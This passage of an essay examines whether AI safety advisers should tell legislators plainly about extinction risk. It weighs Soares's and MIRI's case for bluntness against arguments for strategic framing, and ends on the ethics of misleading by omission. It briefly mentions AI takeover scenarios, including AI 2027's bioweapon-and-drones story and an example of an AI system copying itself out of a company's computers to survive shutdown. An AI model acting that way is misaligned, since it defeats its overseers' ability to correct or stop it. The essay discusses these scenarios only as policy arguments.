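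His standard also covers word choice. He objects to the phrase "help mitigate extreme risks" because it lets the speaker treat the risks as tiny one day and large the next. He says a passenger in a car speeding towards a cliff would shout "stop", not propose a talk about gravity risks. One reader complained that even *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI kills nearly everyone with a bioweapon and hunts the survivors with drones, often refers to AI "taking over" or moving against humans.

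Soares uses "courage" and "cowardice" to describe the content of what people say. He accepts that people who seem arrogant or overconfident annoy listeners and can cause a backlash. In the forum version of the essay, he gives a polite example in which the speaker tells a senator that he need not agree, states the belief, offers to discuss the reasons whenever the senator likes, and proposes working together in the meantime wherever their interests overlap.

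One commenter thought that people were confusing confidence with a willingness to describe strange futures. Speakers can go too far and tell lawmakers about nanobots that turn the universe into paperclips, or be so cautious that they compare AI models with untested vaccines and avoid any example that might sound like science fiction. The commenter thought most people were far too cautious. An adviser who accepts this view could tell a legislator that she fears extinction without committing to a story about how it would happen.

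Another reader noticed that speakers in the passing examples said what they themselves thought, while speakers in several failing ones pressed the listener to agree ("we can all agree that..."). If that difference matters, some of the benefit Soares attributes to courage may come from leaving listeners free to disagree.

A longer argument began when a commenter said that courage also requires calling the people who build advanced AI evil, because otherwise the public will not believe the danger is real. An OpenAI employee who works on alignment, takes the risk seriously and had ordered Soares's book replied that such tactics did not make them want to engage with the people using them. Soares, who was moderating, allowed debate about whether withholding that judgement is a failure of courage, but discouraged debate about whether AI company staff are evil. Speaking plainly about danger does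 not require judging anyone's character, and the OpenAI employee's reaction suggests that such judgements can drive away the kind of ally Soares wants to keep.

### How sure to sound

The first version of the essay advised people to share their concerns "as if they're obvious and sensible". Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed that people should not seem ashamed of their views, but thought it was generally a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when it is not obvious to the audience. Listeners then wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or thinks they are idiots, and they don't feel free to ask, "Why do you think that?"

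Shlegeris recommended stating one's concerns plainly while showing which parts are contentious. He tries to signal that "AI is a huge deal" is easier to accept than the idea that an AI might want to take people's things. He learned this partly from a failed talk in which he hoped for pushback but came across as treating weird beliefs as obvious.

Soares agreed that speakers should consider what their listeners believe, and said he did not want anyone to pretend something was obvious. The essay now advises people to remember how straightforward and widely supported the key elements of their concern are. The adviser can still tell a sceptical legislator that many leading scientists share the worry, and that he may still find parts of it hard to believe.

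Soares was partly thinking of arguments within the AI safety community over whether the chance of catastrophe is above 90% or "only" about 25%. He suggested that when an elected official asks how bad things look, someone used to these arguments may dwell on their uncertainty between the two figures. The official then hears a hesitant answer and misses what both sides believe, which is that companies are building superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing. Soares also thought that policy people concede too much. He said many in Washington believe that sceptics such as the AI scientist Yann LeCun represent the scientific consensus and that only a few radicals object.

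Shlegeris doubted that disputes over whether the risk of extinction is 25% or 90% had much effect. He knew nobody who he thought spoke timidly to elected officials for that reason. Soares replied that most people in the conversations he had seen did speak without the courage of their convictions, though he was unsure whether he and Shlegeris had seen different conversations or interpreted similar ones differently. Another commenter guessed that people stress their uncertainty because they fear their position is unpalatable. If so, their hesitation is strategic, and settling the argument about numbers would not end it.

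One participant gave a different reason for not saying "this is ridiculous and should stop". Someone who puts the risk at about 25% can imagine many ways a movement to stop AI could make things much worse, so they cannot honestly say "stop" without describing what kind of stop they want. The participant compared an unqualified call to stop with Iranian leftists' confident demands for an end to the Shah's regime, when so much depended on how it ended.

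One participant replied that people with such reservations privately wish AI development would stop, but end up telling outsiders that stopping is naive and that they prefer to continue with safeguards. The participant admitted to having sometimes done this, and planned to say more consistently that "obviously I wish people just wouldn't do this". Someone who puts the risk at 25% therefore needs at least two sentences to speak plainly, one about the danger and another about her doubts over the remedy.

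### Small probabilities and the option of silence

Another reader worried that listeners would hear a familiar bad argument, that the chance is tiny but the stakes are so enormous that you must act anyway. Philosophers call an extreme version of this "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and promises an absurdly large reward in return. People often meet such arguments and learn to ignore them without working through the probabilities. The reader had seen many online comments claiming that effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can and have funded much AI safety work, worry about AI for this reason.

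Soares replied that hardly anyone who has studied the issue thinks the chance is really small, and that people who retreat to "even if it's unlikely" do a lot of damage. When others objected that educated sceptics do put it at 1% or less, he pointed out that he had allowed for exceptions. The AI Impacts figures complicate his claim, since about half of the researchers were below 10%. But the adviser who puts the risk at 25% doesn't need the small-probability argument, and if she gives her number, the legislator can see that she isn't making it. A colleague who believes the risk is 1% will have to defend acting on a small chance.

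The commenter who most warmly supported speaking without shame disagreed with Soares about many things, including the claim that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence. The commenter proposed a milder position that people could state with equal confidence: the threat is real and society should do more about it. But the commenter was not convinced that people should always share their concerns, and took the advice to cover only how people should talk once they have decided to speak.

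Soares answers this in his list, which gives the drawbacks of choosing another subject, whatever the tone. But an adviser deciding whether to speak will weigh those drawbacks against the access she expects to keep by staying quiet. If the legislator really would stop seeing her for talking about extinction risk, spending half an hour on bioweapons instead might get her several later meetings. The rest of Soares's list settles the matter only if his claim about palatability is true, or nearly true.

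### MIRI's strategy

MIRI (2024) published a communications strategy on 29 May 2024, a year before the essay. People had been telling Gretta Duleba, then its communications manager, that MIRI should be more diplomatic. They advised her to stay well inside the Overton window and build up status and credibility without risking any of it by being weird. She declined, and wrote that MIRI wanted to "shatter" the window rather than shift it.

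One of her reasons was that MIRI could fill a gap. Many organisations were already building coalitions and bargaining, she wrote, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public. She also thought that audiences were numb to ordinary politics and knew when someone was manipulating them. She thought the most important reason was probably how much MIRI was asking for. It wants the major powers to halt development of the most advanced AI worldwide until people know how to build it safely. She expected the usual political process to reduce most legislation to ineffective compromises, and thought lawmakers would pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understood that the alternative would kill everyone, "including their children".

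Much of this reasoning applies only to groups that want something as drastic as MIRI does. A legislator can support safety testing for chatbots without fearing for his children's lives, so an adviser who wants only testing could agree with all of Duleba's strategy and still not mention extinction. The idea of filling a gap even suggests a division of labour, in which MIRI is blunt and other groups are pragmatic. Soares is less open to that, because he thinks watered-down communication is useless at best and has probably done harm.

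Duleba was also more cautious than Soares about the consequences of speaking plainly. She accepted that MIRI might be "discounted or uninvited in the short term", but expected its reputation for straight talking to survive. She did not expect to convince a supermajority of officially recognised AI experts and did not think MIRI needed to. That could be a weakness if legislators check a blunt claim with those experts before acting. She planned to reach some of the advisers legislators rely on, particularly people with national security experience, and the wider public, whose demands elected politicians want to satisfy.

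MIRI has since expanded this work without softening it. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, published that December, still called AI development a "suicide race". MIRI reported that talks with policymakers felt more productive than a year earlier, but said it remained to be seen how far this would lead to action. It planned to hire someone to measure which arguments and kinds of communication worked. It also promised "ambitious experimentation" in 2026 (MIRI, 2025), and by the middle of that year it had started AI StopWatch, a channel for AI news and analysis.

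### What should happen if Soares is right

If plain speech persuades better, lawmakers who hear about extinction risk directly should respond at least as well as those who hear about bioweapons or deepfakes. This should be true even of lawmakers who have never thought about the subject, whose reactions can't be inferred from the official at the dinner because he was already convinced. Advisers who speak plainly should also keep getting meetings. If many of them lose access for a few months, that would count against Soares's optimism but not against Duleba's strategy, which allows for it. If they never regain access, that would count against both.

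If Soares is right, lawmakers should respond less well to the same claim when the speaker apologises for it. An experiment could test this by varying the apology while keeping the claim fixed. Advisers should also be too pessimistic about how lawmakers will react to hearing their real concern. They could write down the reaction they expect before telling a lawmaker, then compare it with what the lawmaker does. If experienced staff forecast these reactions accurately, Soares's explanation of their silence is wrong.

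But reactions are easy to misread. When Senator Ted Cruz asked Elon Musk on a podcast how real the prospect of "killer robots annihilating humanity" was, some of Soares's friends were discouraged by Cruz's dismissive manner, while Soares was encouraged that the senator had begun to think about the danger at all. If both sympathy and dismissal can be taken as progress, the theory that plain speech persuades better needs a stricter test than whether a conversation seemed to go well.

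Public action by lawmakers would be stronger evidence that plain speech persuades than private praise is. In mid-2025 several members of Congress privately praised the forthcoming book by Soares and Yudkowsky, but none would endorse it publicly. If plain speech works as Soares expects, some privately sympathetic lawmakers should begin to act through speeches, bills and votes, and those who heard the blunt warning should do so more often than those who heard only a milder one.

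## The case for strategic framing

Advisers who keep quiet about extinction risk are usually thinking about future meetings as well as the current one. Few of them defend the practice in print, so most of the signed arguments for it come from people in related roles. These include Anton Leicht, who comments on the politics of AI; tlevin, a forum writer who has directed governance programmes at AI safety groups at Harvard and MIT; and Buck Shlegeris, who has argued with Soares over how certain to sound and which bills to support.

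Together, the three give most of the reasons an insider could offer for strategic framing, which means stressing whichever true concerns the audience will accept. But none of them defends everything the adviser does. Shlegeris thinks people should state their concerns plainly, and Leicht mainly opposes mass campaigning.

### Credibility runs out

tlevin, in *tlevin's shortform*, wrote in 2024 that people in AI safety policy rely too heavily on the idea that a bold demand widens the Overton window. He thought they had neglected models in which a bold demand does harm. Someone can "poison the well", so that listeners distrust even the moderate proposals that follow. In a "clown attack", as people usually use the phrase, listeners dismiss a view because they have mostly seen ridiculous people hold it. By tlevin's account the damage spreads from the speaker to her allies and their ideas.

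An adviser has reason to worry that stating her beliefs about extinction risk will hurt her credibility. A legislator can't check her reasoning about superintelligence, so he judges her by the claims he can check and by how she compares with other experts he has met. If she sounds like a crank on one subject, he will probably discount her advice on testing rules too.

Another version of the argument treats credibility as something that can be used up. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* (2026) argues that people in AI safety lose "credibility with people who don't already agree" whenever they air opinions on the Middle East or housing in San Francisco. The author calls this "hobby politics", as opposed to the "load-bearing" politics that the movement exists to pursue and can't avoid, such as controls on computing power, licensing and treaties. An extinction warning is surely load-bearing,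 so the author's advice to conserve credibility is no argument for withholding the warning, and may even be a reason to conserve credibility for it.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who wants society to work much harder on AI safety, argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that alarm about imminent AGI backfired by making the AI companies more powerful than they deserve to be and drowning out calmer forecasts. Many researchers expect AGI much sooner than Marcus does, but his complaint is mostly about predicted dates. If an adviser tells a legislator that everyone could be dead within two years, the legislator may stop listening in the third year. She gives him no deadline to hold against her if she puts the chance of extinction at 25% and admits that she doesn't know when it would happen.

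People who work on AI safety have said that both boldness and reticence were mistakes. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, a researcher interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked what the field had got wrong. Common answers included putting people off with weird or extreme views and being too insular. Many of the experts criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI took part, so the interviews may overstate how many people in the field regret the extreme views.

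The main risk of holding back to protect credibility is that an adviser will hold back for too long. One commenter on Soares's essay described two ways people worried about AI could fail. They could state their case boldly, lose the argument, and end up with ridicule and powerful enemies. Or they could keep their reputations but never have the argument, because each politician accepts the logic but doesn't want to act first. Speaking more boldly makes the first failure more likely and the second less likely, which the commenter thought was the right tradeoff in mid-2025. The second failure is also harder to notice, because ridicule is obvious immediately but an adviser may take years to realize that a friendly legislator has done nothing.

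Speaking publicly may also have become less risky since 2023. *The current bottleneck is political will* counts 40 sitting members of the US Congress who have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. An adviser who learned to be cautious three years ago may be relying on an outdated sense of the risk. tlevin admitted that he knew of little systematic evidence on either side, and he relied mainly on his impression that the more effective people in Washington habitually look for small wins.

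### Fitting the message to the listener

Lobbyists for any cause lead with whatever the listener cares about. In *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, Leicht describes how well this worked for AI safety in 2023. Politicians knew they didn't understand AI and were glad to hear from experts. Advocates could talk to a conservative about national security and to a liberal about reining in big technology companies. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met prominent safety advocates repeatedly. Leicht credits those meetings with leading to the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and the first international AI safety summit.

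In the discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Shlegeris gave a gentler version of the same advice. He would speak differently about a claim depending on whether the audience accepts it, rejects it, is unsure about it or has never considered it. An adviser who followed this advice could still mention extinction, but would spend longer on the steps in the argument that the legislator finds strange.

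Other insiders go further and change the subject, and some lawmakers have given them an excuse. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said in 2023 that the most advanced AI systems had "freaked out" even him, and he called for regulation. By 2024 he was co-chairing the House's AI task force and had become harder to persuade. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* quotes him telling Politico that fear of advanced models was not enough to legislate on, and that he needed to know which harm a law was meant to prevent. Lieu was asking for a specific threat, which needn't be a smaller one. An insider could take his remarks as a reason to talk about bioweapons, a familiar harm that takes a minute to explain, but could also answer him by describing how an AI system might copy itself out of a company's computers and keep operating after staff tried to shut it down.

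Leicht himself thinks that tailoring the message no longer works by itself. In early 2025, he wrote that politicians now believed they understood AI, often wrongly, and associated AI safety with the Biden administration. A Republican who hears the old proposals described in terms of national security asks whether they are what the other side wanted last year. His staff can also find with one search which side an expert took on SB 1047.

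Some advocates had responded by talking about "AI security" instead of "AI safety". "I think people aren't that stupid," Leicht wrote. He argued that someone will eventually ask what the difference is, and advocates can't answer that Republicans like the word. He thinks support from both parties "has to be bought", which means giving up some policies rather than renaming them. In the subtitle of his later essay *The Real Sycophancy Problem*, he warned that transparent political opportunism could hurt AI policy with both parties.

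None of this shows that a blunt warning would do better. A Republican who suspects a Democratic plot behind testing rules may also suspect one behind warnings about extinction. But framing loses much of its advantage once the listener can tell what the adviser is leaving out. Suppose the adviser signed a public statement about extinction in 2023, and the legislator's aide finds her name on it before the meeting. If the adviser then talks for half an hour about pathogens, the aide still associates her with extinction warnings and has reason to wonder why she didn't mention the risk.

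### Modest rules and large dangers

A legislator and an adviser can support the same rule for different reasons. A law can require an AI company to guard its models from thieves, test them for hacking ability and report serious failures. Those requirements are the same whether the legislator voted for them because of terrorists or because of superintelligence. An adviser who fears extinction may therefore care much more about the text of the bill than about the arguments made for it.

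Shlegeris made roughly this argument about California's SB 1047. He thought the bill would have helped with the risk of an AI takeover, though he wanted much more from regulation. Soares had advised the people drafting it to mention extinction and write stronger rules. Shlegeris objected that a more restrictive bill would have been easier to attack and less likely to pass. He asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it because it was stronger. The AI companies and investors who lobbied against it surely would not have.

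tlevin adds that small wins accumulate. In his view effective people in Washington look for measures that are good in themselves and also "shrink the size of the ask" for the policy they ultimately want. Once a state has a reporting rule, inspectors to enforce it and a legal definition of an advanced model, a stricter rule becomes an amendment rather than an invention. He calls this a ratchet, because such steps are hard to reverse.

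Soares accepts that his version of the bill might have been less likely to pass. He remembers saying so at the time, but expecting it to improve the public conversation, though he allows that this could be hindsight. He thinks the bill as written did no good at best and may have done quite a lot of harm, because it implied that annual safety reports could deal with the problem fairly well and let politicians such as Ted Cruz and J. D. Vance treat the whole subject as red tape for a normal industry. A friend of his who helped write the bill drew the opposite lesson, that it was slightly too controversial and might have passed if it had been a little weaker.

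Another participant in the discussion thought a stronger, clearer bill was politically impossible, so insisting on one would have meant no bill. This person still preferred that to what happened, a public fight that ended in a veto. Leicht is wary of modest bills for a different reason. He warns against "poisoned wins" in state legislatures, because opponents will blame AI safety for every clumsy clause in a large AI bill. He also doubts a law passed in Texas will do much to shape how superintelligence turns out. An adviser who takes this warning seriously would pass up some of the small victories that tlevin recommends.

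A modest rule can also fail to lead to stronger ones. A legislator who has voted to require safety reports may feel that he has dealt with AI, and if nobody has told him about extinction risk, he has no reason to think the reports are only a start. tlevin's argument depends on him supporting further rules, which he is more likely to do if he knows what the first one left undone. An adviser can ask for the modest rule and also explain what it leaves undone.

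### What someone at 25% can sincerely ask for

An adviser may avoid saying "stop" because she doesn't want to make an unqualified call to stop AI. One commenter described this position by comparing such a call to Iranian leftists' demands for an end to the Shah's regime.

People with different estimates of extinction risk react so differently to the word "halt" because they have different amounts to gain and lose from one. For someone who puts the risk at 90%, a halt could lower it by up to 90 percentage points and raise it by at most 10. For someone at 25%, a halt could lower the risk by at most 25 points and raise it by up to 75. Few people expect a bad halt to make extinction certain, but Christiano and Karnofsky both described weak or partial pauses that might backfire. Someone at 25% therefore has good reason to ask what kind of halt is being proposed before supporting it.

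The commenter was careful about milder phrases too. When someone else called the situation unacceptable "by any normal standards of risk management", the commenter replied that no normal standards exist for the future of humanity, and that invoking them seemed as silly as it would have been when Britain or the United States was debating whether to join the Second World War. On this view, a government may have to choose between two very dangerous courses, so it isn't enough to show that one is dangerous.

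This is the most principled of the insiders' arguments because the speaker isn't hiding the policy she prefers. If she thinks careful development with strong rules is better than any halt she is likely to get, testing rules may be her first choice. She differs from someone who argues for a feasible policy while privately preferring a stronger one. A commenter on Davidmanheim's essay described the opposite case, in which someone prefers police reform to abolition but thinks abolition would still be better than the police as they are. The commenter suggested that "defund the police" can be a sincere slogan for such a person, and that speaking only of moderate reforms would mislead people.

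But her doubts about a halt don't explain why she leaves out the 25%. Her estimate of the danger is separate from her opinion of the remedy, and the legislator might weigh the remedies differently if he knew both. She might answer that if he heard "one in four", he would back the first halt anyone proposed, however badly designed. That fear would give her a reason to explain carefully which halts she thinks would do harm, and that is hard to do without telling him what a halt is meant to prevent.

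### Speaking for an institution

Some people keep quiet because of their jobs. A civil servant advises on the government's policy, a congressional fellow drafts what the senator wants, and a researcher at a non-partisan body reports what its evidence supports. If any of them opened a meeting with a personal estimate of extinction risk, listeners might mistake it for the institution's view.

A fellow of the Horizon Institute for Public Service who doesn't mention extinction may simply not expect it. The institute, a non-profit that places technology specialists in government offices and think tanks, defends its fellows by saying that it doesn't "take or advance particular policy positions" or screen applicants for ideology, and that the host office directs each fellow's work. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*,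 published in 2025, counts nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. A source close to the institute told the paper that fellows hold a wide range of views, and some have published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI.

A policy professional's role limits what they can say in their institution's name, but it seldom stops them from answering a question about their own views. If a senator asks a fellow in his office what worries her most about AI, she can answer and say that the opinion is her own. The institution doesn't have the same excuse, because its leaders decide which risks its reports cover and how openly it describes its funders' aims.

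### The Politico story of 2023

Journalists tested the defence from role in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the story for Fortune. Each of the three senators leading work on AI legislation under the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had a fellow. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently unveiled plans to license AI developers, had one who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

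The arrangement was legal because a 1970 law lets non-profits pay such salaries. Politico criticized its purpose, describing the fellows as close to a "powerful influence network" that wanted Washington to concentrate on AI's long-term dangers. Critics feared that this focus would distract Congress from rules that would restrain technology companies sooner.

Insiders can fairly cite the story as a warning. The connection with extinction risk was part of the accusation, and it hurt the fellows even though Lazzaro's account doesn't describe any of them giving a speech about extinction. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, then retold the story as being about a "left-wing billionaire-backed" organisation, which gave Republicans a second reason to distrust the fellows. If a link to people who fear extinction can do this much damage, an adviser may well hesitate to say that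 she fears it too.

But the story also hurt because the influence looked hidden. Lazzaro called it covert and described an operation trying to sway officials "quietly from the inside". This is somewhat overstated, because Horizon had publicly announced that its 2023 fellows were starting work in agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. But many readers learned for the first time who paid for the fellows and what the funder was worried about. People who discover a motive that nobody mentioned tend to assume a worse one. Lazzaro presented the programme as one more way for Silicon Valley to shape its own regulation, alongside the nearly $69 million that five technology companies had spent on federal lobbying in 2022.

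An adviser who had said openly that the AI companies might kill everyone would be harder to mistake for their lobbyist, although some people would still suspect her of advertising how powerful their products are. But openness would not have answered every complaint. Two years later, the Washington Examiner reported that Horizon had received $2.9 million in seed funding from Open Philanthropy and another $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, a foundation run by the same couple, Dustin Moskovitz and his wife. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight called it a conflict of interest for the AI industry to insert staff into Congress to write rules about AI, and he would presumably object just as much if every fellow published an estimate of extinction risk.

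The paper also asked whether a fellow in Senator Jim Banks's office had helped shape a bill giving American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. The office did not respond, and the question remains open. Neither the 2023 nor the 2025 coverage shows that the fellows lost a particular bill because of their connections, so the harm to their credibility is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

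### Guilt by association

Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published two weeks before Soares and Yudkowsky's book, that opponents will blame everyone in AI safety for whatever the most extreme campaigner does. That would include people who have said little, like those in the Politico story. Most people know little about the field, so a noisy protest may be the first thing they hear about it. Leicht recalls how much AI safety suffered from its association with Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive who had funded effective altruist causes before his conviction for fraud.

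Research on environmental protest suggests that radicals can help moderates by making them look reasonable. Leicht accepts this but says it works only if the public sees the two groups as clearly separate. AI safety groups often share funders and friends, and he says senior officials in the Trump administration already trace the funding and dismiss advice connected with it. He wants funders to keep their distance from movement-building, and policy organisations to avoid using the publicity from protests or book launches.

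Leicht also thinks that hidden organisers could undermine genuine public support. In 2025, 99 senators voted to reject a proposed federal ban on state AI laws. He believes they did so because they thought the public really opposed the ban, and that they would have discounted this opposition if they had learned that safety groups had manufactured it.

Events since then have given him examples. The Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction, hired John Sherman to lead its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026). In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. The man police arrested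 had reportedly posted in PauseAI's public chat group, and PauseAI condemned the attack. An adviser who tells a senator that everyone may die has done nothing like this, but some listeners will still associate her with such incidents.

Opponents have made the connection between extinction warnings and Democratic donors part of their campaign. Nathan Leamer of the industry group Build American AI complained to the New York Post of a "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism", as quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. The Post article relied on a Bull Moose Project report, which said that donors around Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had already spent $5.9 billion and that nearly all the candidates they supported were Democrats. Pixel Envy called the article deceptive, but a Republican who has read only the Post may treat any warning about extinction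 as a political opponent's slogan.

Democrats aren't reliably friendlier. Transformer repeats a former Biden official's remark that "on the left they think EAs [effective altruists] are the devil". *Twitter thread on politics of AI safety* describes how such feelings spread when someone contradicts a party's line, because even people who agree with that person come under pressure to condemn them. An adviser's bluntness could therefore harm an ally if he has to denounce her to keep his own position.

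The fear of backlash is well founded, but silence gives poor protection from it. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law, announced a run for Congress in late 2025. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, made him its main target. According to *The Influence Machine*, one of its subsidiaries spent more than $4.4 million against him. The advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a company that supplies immigration enforcement, so they didn't depend on calling him a doomer. The same article reports a second-hand claim that people in Washington now advise members of Congress against taking pro-safety positions at all. If even modest positions attract millions of dollars in attacks, an adviser who keeps quiet about extinction risk to avoid them may be attacked anyway, without having warned anyone.

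The "doomer" label is also hard to escape. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces interviews with people including Hinton, Bengio, and Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member. A careful policy specialist can be given the same label as anyone else who is worried about AI.

Leicht is warning funders and think tanks against organising crowds, which is a separate matter from what the adviser says in a meeting. She could privately tell a legislator that she puts the risk at 25% without joining a protest. Leicht told Transformer that he is wary of explaining extinction risk to people who lack the background to contribute, and admitted to a "huge epistemic gap" between insiders and everyone else. "I don't have a solution to it," he said. Legislators lack that background too, and they can't gain it if the people who meet them leave out the main point. Alex McCoy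 of the advocacy group Humans First called Leicht's attitude "anti-politics", arguing that Congress will act on AI one way or another and will listen to whoever has organised.

### A worked comparison

These arguments conflict, so here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that if the adviser talks only about bioweapons, she has a 50% chance of getting a rule that lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If she speaks plainly and asks for more, she has a 20% chance of getting a rule that lowers it by three percentage points.

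On average, framing gains 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 units and plain speech gains 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so plain speech is slightly better even though it fails four times out of five. The two are equal when the chance of the stronger rule is 0.5 ÷ 3, or about 17%. If the adviser thinks that chance is 20% and it is really 15%, she should have chosen framing. Nobody can estimate such chances to within five points, so an argument based on a single meeting will rarely show which approach is better.

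The adviser's bluntness may also affect colleagues who talk to legislators. If there are ten of them and it lowers each one's success by 0.01 units on average, the total loss is 0.1 and the advantage of plain speech disappears. If it lowers each one's success by 0.02, because legislators now think they are all cranks, plain speech falls to 0.4 and framing is better. If each colleague instead gains 0.01, because they no longer have to bring up the subject first, plain speech rises to 0.7. tlevin and Leicht expect the effect on colleagues to be negative, while Leahy, Alfour and Soares expect it to be positive.

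The ratchet effect tlevin describes makes framing more valuable, because a weak rule may lead to a stronger one. But a legislator who refuses an adviser's request for a strong rule may still offer the weaker one as a compromise.

| Invented assumption, each added to the starting figures alone | Framing | Plain speech |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Chance of the stronger rule is 15%, not 20% | 0.5 | 0.45 |
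| Plain speech costs each of ten colleagues 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Plain speech gains each of ten colleagues 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Winning the weak rule adds 20 points to the chance of a later improvement worth 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Winning the weak rule takes 20 points off that chance, because legislators think they have finished | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| After refusing the strong rule, the legislator grants the weak one a quarter of the time | 0.5 | 0.8 |

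Because an adviser's choice also affects her colleagues, individually sensible choices can leave the whole group worse off. In the 15% case, plain speech gains the adviser 0.45 and framing gains her 0.5, so she frames if she considers only her own meetings. But suppose each person who speaks plainly also gains every colleague 0.01. If she and her ten colleagues all speak plainly, each gets 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55, more than the 0.5 each would get if they all framed. If plain speech hurts colleagues instead, the same reasoning favours restraint, and an adviser who enjoys being blunt damages her colleagues' credibility.

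In the example so far, she must pair a small danger with a small request or a large danger with a large one. She could also tell the legislator about the 25% and ask only for the weak rule. If her candour again gains ten colleagues 0.01 each, she comes out ahead as long as mentioning extinction lowers her chance of getting the weak rule from 50% by less than ten points.

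## Whether selective silence is dishonest

The adviser's decision to spend the half-hour on bioweapons may have been good tactics, but it may still have wronged the legislator. Leahy and Alfour count hiding a belief as lying whenever it predictably misleads. By that definition she lied to him, even if she didn't mean to and even though every sentence she spoke was true.

Alfour uses a wider definition in *On Lies and Liars*, counting as a lie any "anti-information", meaning communication that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker thinks. This includes omissions and misdirection, and it can be accidental. He also accepts that some lies are justified, such as lying to a murderer about where a friend is hiding, or to strangers who pry into one's private life. So even if the adviser has lied in his sense, that alone does not show that she did wrong.

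### Lying, misleading and withholding

Philosophers usually define lying more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition, on which people lie when they tell someone something they believe to be false, intending that person to believe it. The adviser believes what she says about pathogens, and her silence about extinction isn't a statement, because she and the legislator haven't agreed what it would mean. Silence can be a statement where everyone has agreed what it means. In a 1987 California case, a prospective juror committed perjury by not raising his hand in response to questions, because the court took his silence as a "no".

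On the traditional definition, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to believe something one knows is false. People can do this with a true statement, a fake wedding ring or silence. In one encyclopedia example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She truthfully replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, but she went on a date with him the night before. *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood* (Saul 2021) calls this a deliberately misleading statement, meaning that the speaker uses a truth to lead the audience into a false belief. The philosopher Joseph Ellin, quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, also counts deliberately withholding information as deception if it misleads the uninformed person. He says that people can deceive inadvertently, but that anyone who deceives deliberately must want someone to draw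 a false conclusion.

The adviser is withholding something, and whether she is also deliberately deceiving the legislator depends on what she wants, though her words are the same either way. She may want him to think bioweapons are her greatest fear, so that he takes her for a moderate. Or she may just want to spend the time on something he can act on, and wouldn't mind if he knew the rest.

Some writers count withholding information as lying, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but they mean withholding it with intent to deceive. Leahy and Alfour drop the requirement of intent. This weakens their accusation, because if people can lie by accident, calling them liars no longer accuses them of bad faith. Leahy and Alfour define lying "for personal gain" more strictly, as saying things mainly to make people think you believe something you don't, in order to gain influence. That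 is close to what Saul calls deliberately misleading. The stricter definition fits an insider who praises RSPs to seem untroubled, but not one who talks about pathogens because she wants a law about them.

The broad definition also fits ordinary conversation poorly. As *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* points out, people who say only true things still tend to pick the ones that make them look good. A job applicant lists her successes and leaves out her failures. This hardly misleads the interviewer, who knows applicants do it.

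The philosopher Thomas Carson builds such expectations into his definition of lying. He thinks a false statement is a lie only if the speaker "warrants" it, meaning she at least implicitly promises that it is true. When two negotiators each say "that is the highest I can go", and each knows that the other routinely says such things, neither promises that it is true, so on Carson's view neither lies.

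What a listener infers from silence depends on what they expected to hear. Barber (2019), in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*, describes a professor who wants to push a brilliant student out of academia. In his reference, he says only that her English is excellent and that she attends tutorials regularly. Readers expect a referee to mention talent, so they conclude that she has none. A legislator who asks an expert what he should fear from AI expects to hear the worst of it. If he had invited her to talk about AI and biology, he would have much less reason to infer anything about her other fears from her silence.

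### Is misleading any better than lying?

The insiders whom Leahy and Alfour criticise say that they never tell outright lies. Saul (2012) argues in *Just go ahead and lie* that this shouldn't comfort anyone who sets out to mislead, because misleading is no better than lying, all else being equal. As Barber reconstructs her argument, the difference between lying and misleading could matter only through the outcome, the motive or the method. The outcome and motive are the same, and the difference in method, choosing a false sentence or a carefully chosen true one, is morally trivial.

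Barber accepts most of this but thinks it misses a kind of dishonesty between lying and deception in general. He focuses on what a speaker expresses, whether she says it outright or insinuates it. Kant imagined leaving luggage outside his door so that his neighbours would think he was going on a journey. He would deceive them without telling them anything. But if a legislator asks an adviser for the main danger and she replies "a chatbot could help someone start a pandemic", she has insinuated that bioweapons come first. An adviser who just hands him a paper on pathogens is closer to Kant, because she may be deceiving him but hasn't expressed anything false.

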